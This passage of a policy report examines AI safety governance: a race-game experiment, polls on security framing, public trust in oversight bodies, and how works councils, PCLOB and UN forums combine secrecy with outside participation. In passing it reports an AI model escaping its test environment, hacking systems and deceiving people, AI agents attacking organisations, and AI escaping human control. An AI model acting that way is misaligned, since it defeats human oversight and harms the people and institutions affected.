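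The table shows a player's average earnings under these rules in a nine-round game, the expected length, if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

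At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who race earn slightly more than two who are careful. At 90%, two players who race both do very badly, but a careful player whose rival races does even worse. A player whose rival always plays safe also faces a temptation that the table leaves out, because one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, the risk is then only 10%.

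Participants often raced. From the second round on, the 338 people in the main analysis chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted in advance that they would be. People's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe choices, although the researchers had expected it to.

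The rival's choice in the previous round was a much better predictor. If the rival had chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it were roughly twice as high. This result came from a search through the data after the main predictions had failed, so it needs a new test. It also does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both players were reacting to earlier events in the game.

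The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind makes people reckless. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. When a player had just chosen unsafe development, the pattern seemed to reverse, with leaders more likely to keep taking risks.

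Fernández Domingos and Han also built a mathematical model in which simple strategies spread if they earn more. Always racing did best at low risk, while starting safely and then copying the rival did best at high risk. The model roughly reproduced how often participants had raced, but the researchers had chosen the strategies after seeing how participants behaved, so the match is not an independent test.

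### What the race experiment says about rhetoric

The experiment cannot show that talk of a race makes people less careful, because all the instructions described a "technological race" for "technological supremacy". All participants also had a rival and a prize for finishing first, and only the maximum risk varied. To test the effect of the wording, researchers would have to change it while keeping the payments the same, for instance by telling some pairs that they were running two laboratories in a shared research programme.

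The results do suggest one way rhetoric could matter. If people respond mainly to what a rival does, then officials' claims that China will ignore safety may have some of the same effect as China actually ignoring it, whether or not the claims are true. But the participants saw their rival's actual choices on a screen after every round, while governments and companies have to rely on intelligence, guesswork and what the rival chooses to announce. They may discount a claim that they would act on if they could verify it.

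This is also a reason to let rivals check each other's safety work. A company that can see its competitor testing a model properly has less reason to skip its own tests. Fernández Domingos and Han likewise recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments, though they tested none of these measures.

In the game, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. The danger that most worries safety researchers, an AI system escaping human control, could harm everyone, including companies that had been careful. Shared danger could make players more cautious, or it could make them fatalistic, since one player's restraint does not remove the risk that the other creates. Players also could not talk to their rival or appeal to a regulator.

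### From climate conferences to AI testing

Civil society has been part of climate negotiations for decades. Gampfer reports that 1,490 organisations had observer status in 2011 and that 70% of national delegations to that year's conference included civil-society representatives, so removing them would break with established practice. Unions have no such position in AI safety testing, so the more relevant result is that ratings rose when civil society joined a delegation of officials.

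Secrecy is a bigger difference. Participants in the climate experiments had no reason to think that an environmental group's attendance would endanger anyone. People might reasonably want fewer members on a board that discusses how a model could help someone make a weapon. But they might also want more outsiders on a board whose meetings they cannot watch. The finding about public UN meetings on military conflict hints at this, but it concerned openness, not membership.

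The distrust of business representatives may not extend to AI either. People may accept AI companies as necessary members because nobody else understands the models as well, whereas a climate delegation can do without an industry association. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Brazilians preferred technology firms to the government as the author of the rules. How people see business on an AI board probably depends on how much they trust the state that would otherwise be in charge.

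### From approval to compliance

Survey respondents gave opinions on hypothetical institutions, and their answers had no consequences for them. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with rules that match public preferences, but they measured only the preferences. The race experiment is the only study here in which choices affected participants' earnings, but it included no rules to follow, so it did not test compliance either.

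Only a few companies will have to follow rules on testing frontier models, and public approval affects them indirectly, through elections, customers and staff. Giving a union a seat could therefore raise public approval without making any developer more careful.

Guidance on using AI at work is different, because thousands of nurses or teachers have to follow it. If they ignore rules they think outsiders imposed, a union's involvement could improve safety directly. Surveys of the general public are a poor guide to this, because a nurse who knows the union's safety officer may react quite differently from someone who reads in a survey that "a union" took part.

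### A frame-by-membership experiment

A better experiment would independently vary how an AI incident is framed and who sits on an advisory board. British respondents could read about an AI agent that had broken into a hospital's patient records, and about a new board that would advise on testing such systems. Half would read a description of the incident as an attack on national infrastructure, and the other half as a failure to protect patients. The facts of the incident would be the same in both versions.

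Every board would include officials, companies and scientists. One board would have no other members, and the other three would each add one group: a health union, a patients' group or the devolved governments. Combining the four boards with two frames gives eight versions, and researchers would assign respondents to them at random. All eight should describe the same powers and the same rules on secrecy. Otherwise, respondents might assume that a security board met in private, and the researchers would mistake the effect of secrecy for an effect of the frame.

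| Outcome | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Approval | Ratings of the board's fairness and competence |
| Acceptance of an unwelcome decision | Support for a decision that goes against what the respondent had said they wanted |
| Compliance | A paid task with an AI tool, in which following the board's safety rule takes extra time |
| Reporting | Whether people report a fault in the tool when doing so costs them money |
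| Durability | The same questions a month later |

Respondents should also learn whether the union had been on the board from the start, had just joined or had just lost its seat. Bernauer and Gampfer's results suggest that this history could matter more than whether the union has a seat.

If including a union raised acceptance equally under both frames, a government could treat AI safety as a security matter and still benefit from including one. If it raised acceptance only under the patient-protection frame, adopting the security frame would weaken the public case for giving a union a seat. Respondents might also trust a security board more without outsiders, which would support people who want to keep such boards small.

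The study would have to be large. Suppose that ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 typically differ from the average by about 2.5 points, and that adding a union to a board raises them by 0.4, similar to the effects that Dellmuth and colleagues found. The study would then need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. It would need about 4,900 to have the same chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference in the effect between the frames, and nearly 20,000 for a 0.2-point difference. If a small study found no difference, that would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists.

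Another experiment, with officials, could test whether the framing affects whom they invite. Each would read one of the two descriptions and then fill twelve places on the board from a long list, as Bernauer and Gampfer's participants filled a delegation. Half would learn that the board was meant to discuss the problem, and the other half that it was meant to get commitments from companies. The security session at Bletchley differed from the general discussion in both subject and purpose, and this design would separate the effects of the two. Officials would be harder to recruit than online volunteers. Their real invitations might also be more cautious, because an imaginary guest list would not expose them to complaints from a minister or a company.

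## Polls and message tests on framing

Pollsters have asked about most parts of the dispute separately, though mainly in the United States and often for sponsors who want more regulation. Their results do not show that security language wins or loses support overall. It may help with Republicans on some questions, but most apparent effects could have other explanations.

### Two questions about testing

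One comparison looks like evidence that the security frame reduces support. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters about two kinds of testing (*AI Toplines*, 2026). A bill requiring safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems drew 71% support and 13% opposition, while government testing for national security risks drew 59% support and 23% opposition.

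The wording of the questions makes it hard to attribute the gap to the frame. The question about the bill also uses security language, mentioning systems "weaponized by bad actors" and adversaries who exploit American technology, and the national security question ends by asking about "government safety testing". The proposals also differ, since the bill would force companies to run tests, while the other question describes government experts who have been working with companies, which sounds voluntary.

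The survey had eight questions that asked people to support or oppose a single proposal.

| Proposal | Security terms in the question | Support | Oppose | Democrats in support | Republicans in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must test models before release | Weaponised AI, adversaries | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| Companies must protect models from foreign governments | Cybersecurity, national security | 70% | 14% | 65% | 71% |
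| Protection for AI company staff who report risks | National security, alongside public health and safety | 69% | 14% | 68% | 70% |
| Formal safety review before release | None | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Export controls on AI | National security, adversaries | 64% | 16% | 61% | 72% |
| A law to make CAISI permanent | Cyberattacks, bioweapons | 64% | 17% | 67% | 66% |
| Government experts test for national security risks | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |
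| Shared safety standards with other countries | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, adversaries | 55% | 26% | 55% | 49% |

The only question without security terms ranked fourth of the eight in popularity, so those terms alone cannot explain the ranking. Compulsion is a better explanation, because the two most popular proposals both put duties on companies. When respondents to the same survey had to choose, 65% wanted required government reviews and 22% wanted voluntary ones.

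The choice of tester probably does not explain the gap. In a Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 48% of Americans said the government should test AI systems before release, and 37% said each company should. That preference would favour the national security proposal. The order of the questions about the two proposals may have contributed to the gap. The national security question was the first about AI, and the one about the bill came 20 questions later. If voters saw them in the published order, they had read a great deal about AI's dangers by the time they reached the bill.

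In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which favours tighter regulation, reports that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. It treats this as evidence that support survives changes in wording. That is partly fair, since oversight won on every question, but nearly all of the questions changed the proposal along with the wording. Only a randomised experiment that kept the proposal the same could measure the effect of the framing.

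### Do Republicans respond to security language?

National security testing was more popular with Republicans (65%) than with Democrats (56%). The nine-point gap could be due to chance, because the survey's published margin of error implies an uncertainty of about 10 points when comparing the parties. Republicans were also more supportive of export controls and cybersecurity rules, which makes it more likely that the parties really differ.

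But other security questions in the survey don't show this pattern. Democrats and Republicans agreed on making CAISI permanent, although respondents were told it focuses on cyberattacks and bioweapons. When asked whether the government should help companies move quickly or review models for dangers such as bioweapons, 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the review. More Democrats than Republicans (77% to 74%) also put keeping AI from America's enemies ahead of developers' freedom to innovate. Security language may therefore appeal to Republicans more when a proposal targets foreigners than when it restrains American companies.

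Views on AI regulation also depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Some Democrats may have opposed government testing because the Trump administration would be doing it. However, 64% of Democrats backed the formal safety review, even though the question attributed it to White House officials.

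The highest Republican figure comes from ARI (2026), a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Of 750 Republican voters, 81% would let the federal government delay an AI system that national security experts had found to pose a serious cyber or biological threat. Only 53% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The mention of national security experts may explain some of the difference, but in ARI's question the experts had also already found a threat, and few people would want to release a dangerous product.

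### The same penalty for different harms

A better comparison keeps the policy the same and changes the danger. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked voters whether AI companies should face major fines in each of five situations.

| What the AI system did | Voters who wanted major penalties |
|---|---|
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
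| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Voters treated terrorism, a child's death and an attack on infrastructure almost identically. They seem to have cared more about how bad the harm was than whether it was a national security matter. The sponsor, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns for protections for children and for keeping states free to regulate AI, but that gives it no obvious reason to want voters to treat terrorism and suicide alike.

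The question concerned punishment after the harm, so people might still rank the dangers differently when deciding what an institute should test for.

### Safety or a lead over China

The race version of the security frame depends on people accepting some danger to stay ahead. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the US might lose its lead to China. More Republicans supported the stricter rules than opposed them. Swartz works for Change Research, a polling firm that sells access to the full data. In the firm's February survey, more voters expected AI to change people's lives for the worse than for the better.

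In a Gallup survey, an even larger majority, 80% of adults, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, founded to strengthen America's position in technology. The support for caution is more convincing because the survey's sponsor is concerned with competition.

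These majorities still care about the race. In the Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Change Research found in March 2025 that most voters wanted both to keep America's lead and to slow China's progress. RAND, which does much of its research for the US military, reaches a similar conclusion in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. It also notes that Americans made the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek the most downloaded app in early 2025, so concern about China evidently did not stop people from using its products.

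The trade-off in these questions was also mild. Losing "the lead" could mean lower profits for American companies or, as Aschenbrenner feared, defeat in a war, and people who imagined defeat might have answered differently. Some respondents may have thought the US had little lead left. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 36% of Americans believed China was more advanced in AI and 12% believed the US was.

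Americans see competition as a relatively weak reason to build advanced AI. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, 60% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, compared with 83% for curing diseases and 70% for economic growth. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, wants much tighter control of such systems.

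The parties disagree more about working with other countries. Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with others, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A message about danger to all humanity may therefore lose some Republican support if the proposed remedy is an international agreement.

### An early test of arms-race messages

Researchers tested the effect of race rhetoric well before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018, with some of the money coming from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. An experiment from the survey appears in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the US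 and China. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

- A National Security Council official urged the US to invest heavily and stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for AI that benefits all people.

Participants then considered two policies: investing more in military AI, even if that risked a worse arms race, and cooperating with China, even if the United States lost some advantages. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The official's article changed little, perhaps because everyone had already read about the race in the introduction.

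The Hawking article contained the same warning and had no clear effect, so the messenger or the exact wording must have mattered. The results therefore don't show that warnings work better than patriotism. Many people also saw no conflict between the two policies, as 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. A politician could therefore find public support for either policy by asking about it alone.

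### Which messages would make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, rather than just approve of a policy. The Seismic Foundation, which wants public pressure for AI regulation, produced the study with a campaign agency and a think tank.

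There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and picked the strongest and weakest of the four. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly, but it only ranks messages against one another, so even the top message might persuade very few people.

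The jobs theme scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores. The theme closest to national security, weapons of mass destruction, got a modest score and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. No theme dealt with China or cyberattacks, so the test covered only part of the security frame.

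The test also didn't measure action, since nobody had to sign anything. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often thought retraining was up to them, and rarely connected the threat to politics. A union that campaigns on jobs might therefore get plenty of sympathy but fewer letters to Congress than the ranking suggests. Researchers could check this by sending the messages to randomly chosen people and counting the signatures.

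Many people take extinction seriously despite its low score. In the Bryson Gillette survey from the same month, 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and no other risk on the list scored higher. In a separate list for less advanced AI, military uses and mass unemployment tied at 61%. People may think a danger is serious but feel that a petition would do nothing about it, or they may find it too remote to think about for long.

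### A real incident in the script

Real events can make a remote danger easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. The first version of the script quoted Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

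For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an incident named after the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" on belief in future dangers.

The script that worked began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to the incident, and only then raised catastrophe and regulation. It combined the labour, public-interest and security frames. Participants who worried about their children's chatbots could go on to worry about escaped models, which suggests that campaigners do not have to choose one frame.

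The evidence is limited because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and the memo doesn't give the sponsor or the number of participants. The memo also reads like advice to a campaign for regulation. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign may therefore not need to change people's beliefs about extinction to win their approval, though changing those beliefs could still affect how much they care.

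Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting AI chips. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. This is some evidence that concern about a rival can lead to support for shared limits, as it did with nuclear weapons.

### Concern without priority

People who worry about AI may still vote on other issues. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the US and UK, in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. That ranking may have changed since AI agents attacked real organisations in 2026. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

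Jobs connect AI to something people already care about. In April 2026, 69% of the British public and 63% of employers worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI, according to King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Officials and lobbyists have more freedom to decide an issue when it is a low priority for voters. The security frame could therefore change policy by persuading a few ministers or senators, even if it never changes public opinion.

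### Whom people trust to govern AI

Pollsters rarely ask about unions, scientists, governments and companies in the same question. The table gives the closest figures, which are not comparable across rows.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Confidence in groups to develop AI | University researchers 50%, US military 49%, technology companies 44% |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Confidence in groups to manage AI | Technology companies 41%, federal government 26% |
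| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should write the rules | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| AFL-CIO, 2026 | Trust in unions on AI | Positive 38%, negative 12% |

Poll respondents most consistently favour independent experts to decide how advanced AI is developed. In the Bryson Gillette survey, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies, and technology companies came fourth. Respondents who knew least about AI put technology companies first.

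The 2018 figures somewhat support the security frame, since Americans trusted the military to develop AI almost as much as they trusted universities. But people who trust the military to build AI may not want it to regulate AI, and much has happened in the eight years since.

The union figures come from People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, a report in a left-wing labour newspaper on the AFL-CIO's poll of 1,164 registered voters. About half gave neither a positive nor a negative answer. The federation's own release, AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, reports that unions beat employers and both parties as protectors of workers from AI harms. The federation was campaigning for a bigger say over AI, and a question about protecting workers naturally favours unions. The poll does not show whether people would want a union official to help test models for bioweapons or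 would object to it.

In a British survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants stronger regulation, 89% supported an independent AI regulator that could enforce its rules, and 84% feared the government would prioritise its partnerships with large technology companies, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. AISI is not a regulator, so its security mandate alone may not reassure these respondents.

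### The powers of US states

Few Americans want to stop states from regulating AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 16% would bar state regulation, 50% would let states act until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let states set their own rules. Even among Republicans, whose leaders had tried to block state laws, only 20% would bar state regulation. Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home.

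The states look much less popular when a poll asks who should take the lead. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. The two polls are compatible, because someone can want Congress to lead and still want states to act while it delays. But a campaigner could mislead people by quoting either poll alone.

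Toscano and Stone also tested whether the issue might change votes. They randomly varied a candidate's party and position, then asked whether the position made people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation lost support in strongly Republican states, but not elsewhere. People often misjudge how they will vote, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

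The American results offer only indirect support for giving Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland a role in AI safety governance. They concern the power to make laws, whereas the devolved governments asked only to join discussions. The American pollsters also asked about rules for businesses, and British voters may see national security differently.

### When a popular policy may not work

Polls can show that voters would accept slower AI development, which is useful to a government that fears a backlash, but not whether a policy would make anyone safer. For example, 86% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The question did not specify how the switch would work, and the institute's report describes reliable shutdown as a long-standing open problem.

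Support also depends on the alternative offered. In the same survey, 57% chose to ban new data centres in their community when the other option was to allow them with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the other option included safeguards. A government that knew only the first figure might ban data centres that most people would accept with safeguards.

A safety institute should not choose its tests by popularity either. Zhang and Dafoe asked people how important it was to manage various AI problems. Respondents rated a failure of critical AI systems that killed at least 10% of humanity as less important than AI that might harm individuals by acting against its users' values. Zhang and Dafoe think respondents were discounting the catastrophe because it seemed unlikely. That is a sensible way to answer, but people who can examine the systems should judge whether the catastrophe really is unlikely.

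## How other fields combine secrecy with outside participation

Several fields other than AI give outsiders access to secrets and impose legal duties on them. Officials can treat secrecy as a reason to keep a forum small, since someone who helps examine a frontier model may have to keep secrets. Some security talks exclude outsiders even though anyone can watch the meetings online.

### Elected workers who keep company secrets

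In many European countries, employees elect a works council, which the employer must inform and consult about matters such as redundancies. Council members therefore learn commercially sensitive information. The European Union's *Directive 2009/38/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which covers councils in multinational companies, requires member states to prohibit council members and their expert advisers from revealing anything they received expressly in confidence.

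These multinational councils can give opinions but cannot block a decision, although national councils sometimes can. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, including some AI tools. Under the same law, a council member who reveals a trade secret can face up to a year in prison.

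Employers can also keep some information from the representatives altogether. In Norway, they may do so in special cases where sharing it would clearly damage the business. The representatives, or a fifth of the employees, can then challenge the decision before a disputes board, according to Arbeidstilsynet's *Section 8-3. Confidential information*. USP's *Legal status of members of the Works Council* lists both a duty of secrecy and special protection against dismissal for works council members in Austria. This protection makes it hard for an employer to dismiss a member who asks awkward questions.

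Secrecy makes it harder to represent people, because a works council member who cannot tell colleagues about a plan cannot ask what they think of it. Ireland's *Transnational Information and Consultation of Employees Act 1996* reduces this problem by letting members share confidential information with the rest of the council and with certain other representatives.

*How to deal with confidential information* (2021), published by the Austrian union GPA, says that managers often cite confidentiality as a reason to give no information. The right to withhold information is separate from the right to make the recipient keep it secret. An AI forum would have the same problem if developers could refuse to answer any question by calling the matter confidential. A body like Norway's disputes board could decide which refusals were justified.

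### Outsiders who see state secrets

The British government has long had an outsider review its terrorism laws. David Anderson, who held the post, described this in *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* (2014) as three unremarkable ideas that are radical in combination. The reviewer is independent of the government, has unrestricted access to classified documents and security staff, and reaches conclusions that the government promptly publishes, whether or not it likes them. Anderson knew of only two governments that allowed this.

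The reviewer recommends changes, and ministers and Parliament decide whether to make them. A job notice, Counsel's *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*, describes about 156 paid days a year and requires the reviewer to read the more highly classified papers inside the Home Office. As another safeguard, the UK Parliament's *National Security Act 2023* (2023) requires a minister to lay before Parliament the reports on the laws against espionage and foreign interference, excluding any material removed under the Act.

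Readers therefore have to trust a judgement without seeing all the evidence. According to a history on the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's website, this is why the post needs someone whose reputation gives the conclusions authority. A reviewer like this could tell the public whether AISI's secret tests were competent and whether the institute had softened its findings to please a developer. But the reviewer would not answer to nurses or Scottish voters, so the post would not replace a seat for a union or a devolved government.

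The United States chose a board instead of one person. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The board has five seats, and its members can examine classified material.

The board cannot stop a surveillance programme, but it must report to Congress at least twice a year. PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2000ee*, a summary of the statute, lists what the board must disclose, including minority views and any proposals the government carried out against its advice. Under a similar rule for an AI board, the public would learn when ministers had ignored its advice, without the reports revealing how a dangerous model worked.

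Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) credits the watchdog with a major role in exposing misuse of surveillance powers. The best-known leak about those powers came from Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, rather than from the agency's overseers.

### How the American board lost its independence

On 21 January 2025 the White House asked the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign within two days. It dismissed those who refused, which left one member, the Republican Beth Williams. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that in May a federal judge ruled that President Trump had broken the law by firing members without cause, and ordered the reinstatement of the two who had sued. In July a federal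 appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, suspended that order while it considered the case (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

The dismissed members' position got harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court overturned the precedent that had limited presidents' power to fire members of independent agencies (PBS, *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now*). The two members were still contesting their dismissal in November. Their lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's executive office (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

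Meanwhile the board kept publishing. It normally needs three members to conduct oversight, but in October 2024, while it still had them, it adopted a policy that let its staff issue reports without a quorum. In April 2026, when Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702, the staff published a report on it. The section allowed the government to collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, which also captured some Americans' messages. The staff largely praised the power and worried that FBI agents had become too hesitant to search the data for Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* has since described the section as repealed.

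Critics dismissed the report because of who was left on the board. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report", a pun on the board's acronym, PCLOB. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) accepted the findings without question, including a 98.5% rate of FBI compliance with the latest rules on searches. According to the same piece, searches for Americans had continued to drop, from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. But separate figures that the intelligence agencies published the same day show that these searches rose by a third in 2025, from 5,518 to 7,413.

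Anyone could correct that claim because the counts were public. But checking the compliance rate requires secret records, so readers have to rely on whoever has seen them. A board with security clearance therefore needs protection from the government it watches as much as it needs access to those records.

A single official should not be able to remove most of an AI board. Parliament, the devolved governments and outside bodies could each appoint some of the members. The quorum rule is harder to choose, because a strict rule lets a government silence the board by removing its members and a loose one lets whoever remains publish in the board's name. The board could allow reports without a quorum but require each to state on its cover that the board had not approved it.

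### Public talks that block outsiders

In the UN's Global Mechanism on cybersecurity, which held its first substantive session in July 2026, only states negotiate and decide on rules of behaviour online. Under rules the UN published in 2025, accredited organisations may attend the formal sessions and speak in slots reserved for them. They may also speak after the states if there is time and the chair agrees.

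The rules let a single state block an applicant organisation. The state must tell the chair that it objects but need not give a reason. The chair can then consult for up to three months and propose admitting the organisation if there is consensus.

In 2026 states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part in the UN's new cyber mechanism, and Russia alone objected to 43, according to Hakmeh and Kaspar's *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (2026). They note that the blocked organisations included security companies and teams that respond to attacks, as well as campaigners. Their own organisations were among those blocked, but both sides accept that the objections happened. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports Russia's reason, that some groups had made politicised statements in the past, and adds that European states rejected some Russian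 applicants. At the July session, some states defended the objections as permitted by the rules and useful for keeping politics out, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

The UN publishes transcripts of the session, so secrecy does not explain the rejections. The rejected groups can still join the mechanism's informal working groups, which the UN broadcasts. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) objects that outside advice counts for much less after states have negotiated the outcome.

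An AI forum would risk the same problem if every member could veto a newcomer. A developer could keep out a charity that had criticised its models, or a government could keep out a union it disliked. Requiring a majority vote and a published reason would make this harder.

### Did joint safety committees prevent injuries?

None of these arrangements comes with a measure of whether outsiders made anyone safer, but research on British factories does. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) uses a 1990 survey to compare injury rates in 432 private manufacturing workplaces. In some, a joint committee of managers and workers dealt with safety, while in others management handled it alone. The comparison adjusts for size, industry, region and the make-up of the workforce.

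One study estimated that workplaces where unions chose all the workers' representatives on the safety committee had less than half the injury rate of workplaces where management consulted nobody. Government bodies cited the finding in support of worker involvement, and the TUC's *The Union Effect* still cites it as evidence for union committees.

In *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) tried to reproduce the results from the same survey. The table gives both sets of estimates, in injuries per 1,000 employees.

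| Who dealt with safety | Original study, 1995 | Repeat analysis, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions chose all worker members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Safety committee, unions chose some worker members | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions chose no worker members | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The large advantage disappeared, and none of the remaining differences in the table was statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues blamed the size of the original model, which had 42 variables for 432 workplaces, so some categories contained only a handful of factories. Small differences in how they sorted the workplaces changed the result.

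Combining all seven forms of worker involvement into one group gave an estimated rate of 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees with some form of involvement and 3.4 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later survey, from 1998, the gap was only 0.7 on a base of 16.3.

It is harder to establish whether safety committees reduce injuries. Workers in dangerous factories have more reason to join a union, and in 1990 only unionised workplaces had a legal right to demand a committee. Committees could therefore be more common in dangerous workplaces, which would hide any reduction in injuries they brought about. They may also encourage people to report injuries that would otherwise go unrecorded. Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, concluded that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there, although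 Nichols and colleagues criticised the statistics. Another analysis of the 1998 survey found that unions and joint arrangements led to more reported injuries and illnesses.

Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for this by using pay, among other things, to predict which workplaces would have joint arrangements. They estimated injury rates of 26 per 1,000 with joint arrangements and 36 without. Both figures are far above the observed average of 16, so the size of the effect is hard to believe. The method also works only if pay has no separate link with injuries, which is doubtful because well-paid jobs are often safer.

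Nichols and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that safety should not be left to management alone, which fits most of their results. The surveys do not show that union-appointed members do better than other workers. These findings give some support to involving hospital staff in the safety of the AI tools they use, but much less to reserving staff seats for union officials.

British experience also suggests that employers may not set up committees unless the law requires it. Beaumont and Leopold (1982), in *A failure of voluntarism*, describe how an attempt to set up voluntary committees failed and Parliament turned to legislation.

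### Votes for employers and workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, lets employers and workers vote, not just advise. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes independently. A new convention, the ILO's form of treaty, needs a two-thirds majority. Governments therefore cannot pass one on their own, but governments and workers together can outvote the employers.

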